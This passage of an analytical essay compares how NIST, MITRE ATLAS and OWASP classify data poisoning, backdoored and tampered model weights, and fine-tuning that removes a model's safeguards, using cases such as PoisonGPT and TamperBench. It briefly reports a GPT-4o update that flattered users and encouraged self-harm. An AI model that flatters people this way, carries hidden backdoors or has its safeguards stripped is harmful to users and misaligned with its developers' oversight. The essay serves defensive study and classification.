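| Records of where data and models came from | Help avoid untrusted sources | Help find the original file | Help only if the publisher has a bad reputation |
| Proof of honest training | No help if the agreed data contain the poison | Detects the edit if the proof covers the final weights | Helps, if the publisher can supply it |
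| Testing the model and limiting what it can do | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Proof of honest training is still mostly theoretical for large models. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and that producing it takes much more work than the training itself. The proof suits a customer who rents computing power to run a standard training program, but it is much harder to apply when the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise.

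Further training is less certain to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoor can survive such training, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived a full run of it.

The table does not divide neatly into data and weights, because a checksum can protect either a dataset or a model and is useless for both if the original was malicious. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend that developers train only on data digitally signed by a known source, but they warn that known sources can also have reasons to mislead. Whether a trustworthy original exists therefore matters as much to a defender as whether the attacker changed data or weights.

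Attacks that need different defences can still belong in the same category. The Berkeley group's causative class already includes such attacks. For example, the filter test that Barreno and colleagues used worked well against dictionary attacks but poorly against attacks aimed at a single future message. If training attacks are defined by their effect, it is reasonable to group together attacks that change what a model has learned, and doing so helps defenders remember that a backdoor can be introduced in several ways.

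Calling the whole family "training attacks" is less reasonable. An edit to a finished model happens after training, and the label could lead a defender to search a dataset that was never at fault. It would be better to keep the family but divide it by whether the attacker changed the data, the training process or the finished weights. NIST's list of attacker capabilities comes close to this division, but its stages of learning do not. An incident report should also record when the change happened. If someone edited the weights after release, the company can compare fingerprints and restore the original file. It may have no clean version if the training data was poisoned, and may have to train the model again.

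## Whether removing a model's safeguards is an attack on anyone

When an outsider publishes a model with a hidden backdoor, the victim is the company that adopts it. A victim is harder to identify when the person who changes the model also uses it, as in the fine-tuning service and downloaded weights cases, because the altered model does what that person wants.

Removing a model's safeguards can be seen as an attack on the developer's usage policy, which would group it with jailbreaks. It can also be seen as preparation for harming other people, which would group it with the tools that attackers collect. Or it may be misuse that doesn't attack any system, in which case it belongs in guidance on releasing models.

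### How well safeguards survive fine-tuning

If safeguards survived fine-tuning, developers would keep some control over a model after others downloaded it. Early evidence suggested that this control is weak. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning on a few examples could weaken a model's safeguards, and that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken them too.

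*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later ran a broader test on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Tampering could make each of them answer harmful requests and still keep at least 90% of its score on a general test of ability. These models had at most about 8 billion weights, but preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

New defences have had mixed results. The defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. Casper and colleagues suggest that leaving whole fields of science out of the training data can give more durable protection, though this does not make refusals durable. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that safety measures in a model's original training may add little or no resistance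 to tampering.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, that harmful fine-tuning did not make defended models more likely to comply in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. But the test kept the defence's cut-off fixed, and someone who has the weights can change any part of the file. Hossain and colleagues also cite a finding by Casper and colleagues that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while independent testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred.

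### Whether the altered model makes an error

The Berkeley scheme has trouble with safeguard removal because it treats an integrity violation as a false negative, a mistake in which the defender's system passes something harmful as harmless. In the 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues, the cost function depends on the item x, its true label y and the filter's label f(x), so someone has to decide y before anyone can count errors.

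The same notation works for refusals if we treat the model as a filter that labels each request "answer" or "refuse". Suppose the developer wanted the model to refuse eight of 100 requests, but it answers all 100 once its safeguards are removed. That is eight false negatives by the developer's labels, but none by the labels of the person who removed the safeguards.

In a fine-tuning service, the provider runs the model and sets the rules for its use, so there is a reasonable case for using the provider's labels. When someone changes a model at home, that person also runs it and decides what it is for, and by their labels the system makes no errors. The attacker and the defender are then the same person, and Barreno and colleagues write that the two "would not be adversaries if their goals were aligned".

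Hossain and colleagues' definition of success raises the same difficulty, because it requires the model to still work after its safeguards are removed. They count tampering as successful only if the model complies more and keeps most of its ability, since a compliant but incompetent model would be little help to a wrongdoer. When they dropped the ability requirement, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

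### An attack on the developer's policy

MITRE groups safeguard removal with jailbreaks. The best argument for doing so is that both override a developer's decision to train the model to refuse, whether or not anyone is later harmed.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft NIST guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, distinguishes unauthorized access from unauthorized use. Someone who breaks into a server and copies the weights has gained unauthorized access. Unauthorized use means abusing legitimate access, for example by jailbreaking a model or violating its terms of service. A customer who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals, against the provider's rules, fits the definition of unauthorized use well, because the customer has permission to fine-tune the model but not for this purpose.

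The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests that developers consider giving vetted outside researchers access to models with fewer safeguards. Those researchers may end up with much the same model as the customer, but they haven't attacked anyone, because the developer gave them permission.

The provider can also respond. Hossain and colleagues group defences by whether they apply before release, during fine-tuning or after it, and point out that the last two groups need someone in central control of the fine-tuning. The table compares the two cases stage by stage.

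| Stage | Fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has access | The provider can train the model to resist tampering, or decline to offer fine-tuning | The developer can train the model to resist tampering, or decline to release it |
| Choosing the examples | The provider can inspect them | Nobody else sees them |
| During fine-tuning | The provider can add safety examples or remove suspicious ones | Nobody else takes part |
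| Before the altered model is used | The provider can test the model and withhold it | Nobody else can test it |
| During use | The provider can filter answers and close the account | Nobody else can intervene, though a hosting site can remove shared copies |

The provider's checks are far from perfect. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent to audit fine-tuning jobs. It detected 56.2% of hostile jobs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. *CANARY* (2026) reports that one test of a model's answers revealed harmful fine-tuning only when at least about 7.5% of the data was harmful. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) instead looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning in the changes to the weights, which a provider can examine because it has the model from before and after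 fine-tuning.

The answer given for jailbreaks is weaker for downloaded weights. If the developer's licence forbids removing the safeguards, someone who removes them is arguably engaged in unauthorized use, but if the licence allows any modification, the same act breaks no rule. This dependence on permission does not invalidate the answer, since logging in with another person's password is also an attack only when done without permission.

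The larger difficulty is that the developer has almost nothing left to defend. According to Tse and colleagues, the developer cannot trace misuse of a released model to a source, and a corrected version helps only if users adopt it. The developer might sue over a broken licence, but it would first have to discover the breach.

### Preparation for harming other people

If removing a model's safeguards is preparation for an attack, the victims are the people someone later uses the model against. Some of this harm is already widespread. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tse and colleagues add that users can fine-tune a model or edit its weights to remove any labels it puts on its output, which makes fakes harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise.

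This answer treats removing safeguards through a fine-tuning service the same as removing them on a home computer, which makes sense from the victim's side. A phishing email written by a model without safeguards does the recipient the same harm either way. It also doesn't matter that the removal itself harms nobody, because MITRE's Resource Development tactic already covers such preparation.

Many people who want a model without safeguards are not preparing to harm anyone. MITRE notes that people may build uncensored models for defensive as well as offensive cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues count defensive work among the benefits of releasing weights, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities and respond to incidents.

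MITRE's entry on software tools already covers ordinary programs designed for legitimate use that an adversary uses maliciously. A model without its safeguards can be treated the same way, as part of an attack only once someone obtains it for a malicious purpose.

The attacker-tool answer works well for an analyst who is reconstructing an incident and already knows the later steps. It is less useful to a provider deciding whether to hand over a customer's fine-tuned model. The provider may be able to tell that the refusals are gone, but usually not what the customer plans to do. If it waited for evidence of harm to someone else, it would lose its best opportunity to act. The answer therefore suits downloaded weights better than a fine-tuning service, and it applies only when someone goes on to use the model against other people.

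### Misuse for developers to manage before release

If removing safeguards attacks no system, it is more useful to ask whether the developer should have made the removal possible. The AI Safety Institute writes mainly for a model's initial developer, who controls how other people first get access to it. It advises developers to consider when to allow fine-tuning through a service, because customers can use fine-tuning to reduce refusals. It also suggests offering a model through a service before publishing the weights, since developers have very few ways to withdraw weights afterwards. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues accept part of this reasoning, observing that release decisions affect what attackers can control.

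Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update was too flattering and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous abilities before releasing a model's weights than before offering it through a service.

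To apply such limits, a developer has to know what the model can do without its safeguards. The direct way to find out is to remove them, which is called a model tampering evaluation. The AI Safety Institute recommends fine-tuning a model during testing to bring out its full abilities. It also advises developers to find the lowest level of access, from a limited service to the weights, at which testers can get past the safeguards and misuse the model.

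Che and colleagues (2025) measured how results from tampering relate to results from hostile inputs in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Casper and colleagues consider tampering tests necessary for judging the real risks of open-weight models, because people can do more with the model file than prompt it. In these tests, removing the safeguards is a safety measure, which counts against treating removal as an attack in itself.

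Release guidance is well suited to models with downloadable weights, because release is the last decision the developer fully controls. However, the AI Safety Institute's draft covers only models that have at least tens of billions of weights and could pose a serious risk to public safety, so it would exclude all 21 models in the main TamperBench experiments. Following the draft is also voluntary, and a developer who ignores it cannot undo the release.

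Guidance on release can help a provider decide whether to offer fine-tuning, but a provider that offers it still faces customers who hide what they are doing. Egler and colleagues tested their agent on eight kinds of hostile fine-tuning, all of which had got past basic checks of the training examples. Because these customers are trying to evade the provider's defenses, it is reasonable to record what they do as an attack on the provider.

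### When a customer weakens safeguards by accident

An ordinary customer can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples severely weakened them, and notes that such examples can pass the usual screening. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data could still recognise harmful requests but had become more likely to comply with them.

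Harmless fine-tuning usually weakens a model's safeguards less than deliberate removal does. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, one model's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering, using the most damaging settings for each.

The AI Safety Institute, NIST and MITRE do not cover a customer who removes a model's safeguards without wanting to get round a policy or harm anyone. The AI Safety Institute limits its draft guidance to deliberate misuse and excludes accidents. Vassilev and colleagues leave failures without an adversary out of NIST's taxonomy, and MITRE describes its techniques as things that adversaries do. Tse and colleagues cover both deliberate and unintended loss of safeguards, but they list tampering as a misuse risk and unintended loss as an accident risk.

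Suppose a bank fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own letters, and the model begins to answer some requests that the bank wants it to refuse. These are false negatives by the bank's own labels, though no adversary caused them. Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards at home, by contrast, gets a system that does what they want. If the test for an integrity violation is whether the system makes an error, the bank's accident looks more like one than the deliberate removal does.

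Accidents may still belong in a catalog of attacks, because a provider can see the training examples and the resulting model but not the customer's intentions. *Antibody* (2026) describes a defence against harmful data that users submit "intentionally or unintentionally". Egler and colleagues are also willing to interrupt harmful fine-tuning even when it is unintentional, and they attribute some of their agent's errors to real weaknesses it found in the harmless jobs.

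Intent matters more when the provider decides how to respond. As an illustration, if one in 1,000 fine-tuning jobs were hostile, 100,000 jobs would include 100 hostile ones. An agent with the rates that Egler and colleagues report would flag about 56 of those and 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs, so about 95% of the flagged customers would be innocent. The real proportion could be quite different, since the 1% false-positive rate comes from only 100 audits of five harmless models.

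A provider that closed every flagged account would therefore mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. It would do better to first withhold the model, test it further and repair any weakened safeguards. It could then close the account if it found signs that the user had removed them deliberately.

A catalog of adversaries can include accidental loss of safeguards as a weakness for defenders to check. MITRE already does roughly this when it advises developers to test a model again after fine-tuning. Listing the accident as an adversary's technique would imply an attacker who does not exist and make deliberate removal look more common than it is. If an attacker later gets harmful answers from a model that a bank accidentally weakened by fine-tuning, the incident report can record the attacker's prompts as the technique and the fine-tuning as one reason they worked.

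## Whether the three catalogs agree about the same attack

NIST, MITRE and OWASP have not reconciled their entries, so how easily an analyst can match an attack in one catalog to its label in the other two depends on the attack. The match is fairly easy for an altered model that a company downloads, but much harder for safeguard removal, where the official tables linking the catalogs help little.

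### PoisonGPT

In 2023, researchers at Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that left out one letter of the original's. On a benchmark for toxic language, the altered model's accuracy was within 0.1% of the original's, so an ordinary comparison would probably have missed the change. Hugging Face disabled the copy after the researchers disclosed the exercise.

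MITRE divides this demonstration, known as PoisonGPT, into seven steps:

| Step | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers download the original model | T0002.001 | Resource Development |
| They edit its weights | T0018.000 | AI Attack Staging |
| They compare its performance with the original's | T0042 | AI Attack Staging |
| They publish it under the lookalike name | T0115.001 | Resource Development |
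| Users could download it and build it into applications | T0010.003 | Initial Access |
| People could lose trust in those applications | T0031 | Impact |
| People could lose trust in the original developers, or in AI generally | T0048.001 | Impact |

OWASP cites PoisonGPT as a case of "Direct Tampering" in its 2025 supply-chain entry and lists it among the references for its poisoning entry. The supply-chain entry fits PoisonGPT even better since the 2026 revision. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a vendor's guide to the list, OWASP widened the entry to cover misrepresented model files.

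Under NIST's definitions, PoisonGPT is model poisoning through the supply chain (NISTAML.051). The researchers had model control because anyone could download the weights. The model's false answers about the moon landing violate integrity, but they need no secret trigger, so the model has no backdoor.

The three catalogs broadly agree on what the PoisonGPT researchers did, but less on whether it counts as a real attack. MITRE calls it an exercise, although an earlier MITRE announcement listed it among incidents from 2023. OWASP calls it "an actual attack".

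How a source defines a poisoned model affects how many attacks it counts. Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* (2025) reports no confirmed case of malicious actors releasing a poisoned model to the public. But PromptRiskDB, which reproduces an older version of the ATLAS text, lists a real incident from February 2025 under the technique for publishing poisoned models. The models in that incident contained malware, which MITRE counts as poisoning and Barracuda apparently does not.

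### The four cases under four schemes

| Case | Early scheme | NIST, 2025 | ATLAS, July 2026 | OWASP LLM list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Causative | Data poisoning (.013) or backdoor poisoning (.023) | Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | Poisoning (LLM05), and Supply Chain (LLM04) if a supplier provided the data |
| Published model | Unclear, and no class if the outsider edited the weights directly | Model poisoning through the supply chain (.051) | Poison AI Model (T0018.000), Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115.001) and AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010.003) | Supply Chain (LLM04), and probably Poisoning (LLM05) |
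| Fine-tuning service | Causative by its wording | Fine-tuning circumvention (no identifier) | Poison AI Model (T0018.000), and perhaps LLM Jailbreak (T0054) | Poisoning (LLM05) |
| Downloaded weights | Causative by its wording, but no class for direct edits | Fine-tuning circumvention (no identifier), but no name for direct edits | LLM Jailbreak (T0054), and Generative AI (T0016.002) if the model becomes a tool | Poisoning (LLM05), at least for fine-tuning |

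The last two OWASP cells depend on what OWASP means by "fine-tuning subversion", which it added to the poisoning entry in 2026. Respan describes this as using the tuning process "to strip safety behavior or install targeted triggers". If that is accurate, the entry covers safeguard removal.

Poisoned data causes the least disagreement, and it is also the only case that closely resembles what the Berkeley group had in mind.

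A published model gets one label from NIST, three from MITRE and probably two from OWASP. MITRE's labels describe separate events, while OWASP's describe much the same event in different ways. An analyst who converted MITRE's labels one by one into OWASP's could make a single attack look like several.

Safeguard removal is harder to translate between ATLAS and NIST. MITRE uses Poison AI Model (T0018.000) both for an outsider who publishes a backdoored model and for a customer who strips a model's refusals through a fine-tuning service. NIST separates the two by the attacker's goal, which T0018.000 does not record. Depending on the goal, the type of system and the route, T0018.000 could correspond to any of NIST's three identifiers for model poisoning, or to fine-tuning circumvention, which has no identifier. Translating from NIST to ATLAS is also ambiguous, because "fine-tuning circumvention"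 does not specify whether the person used a provider's service or their own machine, and an analyst needs to know that to choose the ATLAS entry. In both cases the analyst has to go back to the original incident report.

The largest gap is in the coverage of someone downloading a model and editing out its refusals by hand. Only MITRE clearly names this act, but the tactics in its entry do not fit a person working alone at home.

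### Whether "supply chain" is a kind of attack or a route

NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS each have a supply-chain heading. If the heading names a kind of attack, the attacks under it should have something in common besides how they reach the target system.

MITRE's case studies suggest that the three catalogs do not agree about the same attack. MITRE uses its supply-chain technique for PoisonGPT's altered weights, for a shared notebook of research code that could steal files from a victim's Google Drive, and for a software package whose name language models had invented. Researchers uploaded an empty package under that name to see who would install it, and recorded more than 30,000 downloads. In another case study, the supply chain delivers a file of malicious instructions that make an AI coding assistant produce unsafe code, and no model is altered.

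OWASP's 2025 entry is broader still. Besides tampered models and poisoned datasets, it includes outdated components, unclear software licences and a supplier that changes its privacy policy so it can train on customers' data. Several of these risks involve no attacker, but in all of them a company depends on something it did not make.

An intruder could also break into a company's server and replace its language model with the file that Mithril Security published. The model would give the same false answer, and nobody could tell from the weights how the file got there. With MITRE ATLAS, an analyst can record the edit as T0018.000 and leave out the supply chain. The generative part of NIST's index lists model poisoning only under supply chain, so the analyst would have to record the intrusion under a heading that does not describe it or use an identifier meant for predictive AI.

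There are still reasons to treat supply-chain attacks as one category. Some of them exploit trust in a supplier, as PoisonGPT did with its lookalike name. The attacks also share some defences, such as checking who published a file and keeping an inventory of components. A builder deciding what to check before downloading a model will find one supply-chain heading more useful than five headings sorted by what the file contains.

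But those defences target the delivery, and the company still has to deal with the package or model it received. It can replace an infected package with a clean one, but if it has fine-tuned an altered model on its own data, it may have to repeat that work on a sound model. On balance, "supply chain" better describes the route of an attack, and an incident report could record it separately from whatever the attacker changed.

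MITRE comes closest to doing this because it has a separate technique for supply-chain compromise, but it applies that technique inconsistently. In one case study, researchers bought expired web domains that a large public dataset still pointed to, and confirmed from requests to those domains that people were still downloading the dataset. MITRE records the publication of a poisoned dataset and the damage to models trained on it, but not a supply-chain compromise, even though that technique covers data. It does record one for PoisonGPT, because users "could have downloaded" the model. A count of supply-chain compromises in ATLAS would therefore include PoisonGPT but not the dataset, although the researchers had evidence of real downloads.

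### What the official mappings connect

OWASP has published two sets of links between its lists and other frameworks. The 2026 LLM list has an appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, which Invicti names:

- from MITRE: ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, a catalog of software weaknesses
- from NIST: the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion for generative AI
- from OWASP: the list for AI agents, guidance on data security and a system for scoring vulnerabilities
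- from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group: the AI Controls Matrix

OWASP's appendix maps its risks to two NIST documents, but not to AI 100-2, the NIST taxonomy that classifies the same attacks. This is easy to miss because OWASP's summary says only that the list maps to "NIST". The two documents in the appendix advise organizations on managing risk. They can help a company decide who should review a model before it goes into use, but they do not define model poisoning or separate it from fine-tuning circumvention.

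The earlier links to ATLAS were also imprecise. OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry defines only data poisoning, but it lists T0018, which covers changes to the model, as the related ATLAS technique. T0020, on poisoned training data, would have been a closer match. The link also uses T0018's old name, and a reader who looks up the number today will find a broader definition than the one OWASP meant.

The new appendix deals with this by citing a fixed version of each framework, which prevents the links from changing meaning unnoticed but allows them to go out of date. OWASP published the list three days after MITRE merged its ATLAS entries for publishing poisoned material. If the appendix cites an earlier version of ATLAS, any link to the old entries will lead to a retired number.

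The second, larger set of links is in OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU's AI Act. A control is a measure that an organization takes to reduce a risk, such as checking a file's signature. The mapping helps a company find which of its existing controls cover a given risk. It is weaker evidence that two entries mean the same thing, because one control can help against very different attacks, as checking signatures does against both malware and altered weights.

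Even within MITRE, the links are incomplete. D3FEND, its catalog of defences, connects attacks to defences through the digital objects that both involve, such as files. The D3FEND page for T0018.000, *Poison AI Model*, repeats the ATLAS definition but lists no such objects yet, so it does not connect the attack to any defences.

Security vendors also translate between the catalogs, and sometimes simplify them. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* describes poisoning in NIST's taxonomy as "the integrity member of that family", alongside evasion and privacy attacks. This leaves out the poisoning attacks that NIST lists under availability.

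### What OWASP's incident record can show

For the 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them, or about 86%. Respan reports that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The incident record counts for a quarter of each risk's ranking, and the practitioners' vote counts for the rest. If both are scored on the same scale, a risk that leads another in the vote ranks higher unless the other's lead in the incident record is more than three times as large.

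Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's top ten, though it would have dropped off the list if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone. Misinformation ranked much higher in the incident record than in the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation for the low prompt injection count: teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

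That explanation is plausible, but a similar one could be given for almost any risk with a low count. For altered weights, a more likely explanation is that nobody notices the change. Vulnerability databases are also better suited to recording flaws in named software than changes in what a model has learned.

Invicti, Respan and Infosecurity Magazine all describe where the vote differed from the incident record, but none has yet given a separate incident count for Supply Chain or for Data and Model Poisoning, the two entries most relevant here. The final order does not show which of the two had more incidents, because it depends mostly on the vote.

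Supply-chain attacks are more prominent in another count. The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), by the security company Intrinsec, found the most public reports for two groups of threats, supply-chain attacks and the abuse of tools or agents. But Intrinsec counted research cases as well as real incidents, so a demonstration like PoisonGPT can add to the total without anyone having been attacked.

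Because entries overlap, all such totals depend on the counting rule. For example, ten incidents in which companies downloaded something harmful might consist of four poisoned datasets, three models with altered weights and three infected software packages.

| Counting rule | Supply Chain | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| One label, chosen by route | 10 | 0 |
| One label, chosen by what the attacker altered | 3 | 7 |
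| Every label that applies | 10 | 7 |

Each rule is reasonable, but the first two rank the risks in opposite orders. The third produces 17 labels from ten incidents, which is a problem only if someone adds the labels up. Multiple labels do occur in practice. According to Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026 Agent Security Taxonomy*, a news aggregator's summary, OWASP gave a single breach of tax and voter data three labels from two of its lists.

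The direct way to find out how much this matters would be to have several people classify the same incidents independently and see how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because people who guess will sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts sort 100 incidents into Supply Chain or Poisoning. Each chooses Supply Chain 60 times, and they agree on 70 incidents. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, so κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. Invicti and Respan report how many incidents OWASP could classify, but give no such figure. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between two neighbouring risks comes from the incidents and how much from the people sorting them.

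### Whether the overlap does any harm

These differences are reasonable because the catalogs serve different readers. A builder wants to know what to check before using a model, an analyst investigating a break-in wants the attacker's steps in order, and a researcher wants terms that fit the literature. For PoisonGPT, OWASP's warning helps the builder, MITRE's seven steps help the analyst, and NIST's definition helps the researcher. Combining them into one scheme would probably make all three worse.

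OWASP also emphasizes in its 2026 guidance how far AI security risks now overlap, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Respan says OWASP put newer attacks under existing headings because thin new categories would have fragmented the list with no benefit. This is sensible for a list that people use as a set of warnings.

The reply works better for OWASP and MITRE than for NIST. NIST (2025) wants its terms to inform other standards by "establishing a common language" for the field. A common language requires some way to tell when two categories mean the same thing, even if not everyone uses the same categories. An official table linking NIST's identifiers to ATLAS techniques and OWASP risks would be a modest start, if it distinguished exact matches from related entries.

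Overlap also causes more problems when organizations use the entries to divide up work. Suppose a company's purchasing team is responsible for Supply Chain and its machine learning team for Poisoning. A malicious adapter from an outside supplier falls under both. The purchasing team might check the supplier and assume the machine learning team will test the adapter, while the machine learning team assumes an approved supplier's adapter is safe. An outside tester may not catch the mistake because, as Respan points out, testing for either risk requires a view of how the company builds and stores its models, which a tester who can only chat with the finished application lacks. The company can avoid this by naming one person who must approve every adapter, regardless of which entry the risk falls under.

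All three catalogs now have at least a name or an entry that roughly fits a customer who uses a fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals. But little of the accompanying advice is meant for the service's provider, which would have to work out its own duties, and the danger is that nobody will take responsibility.
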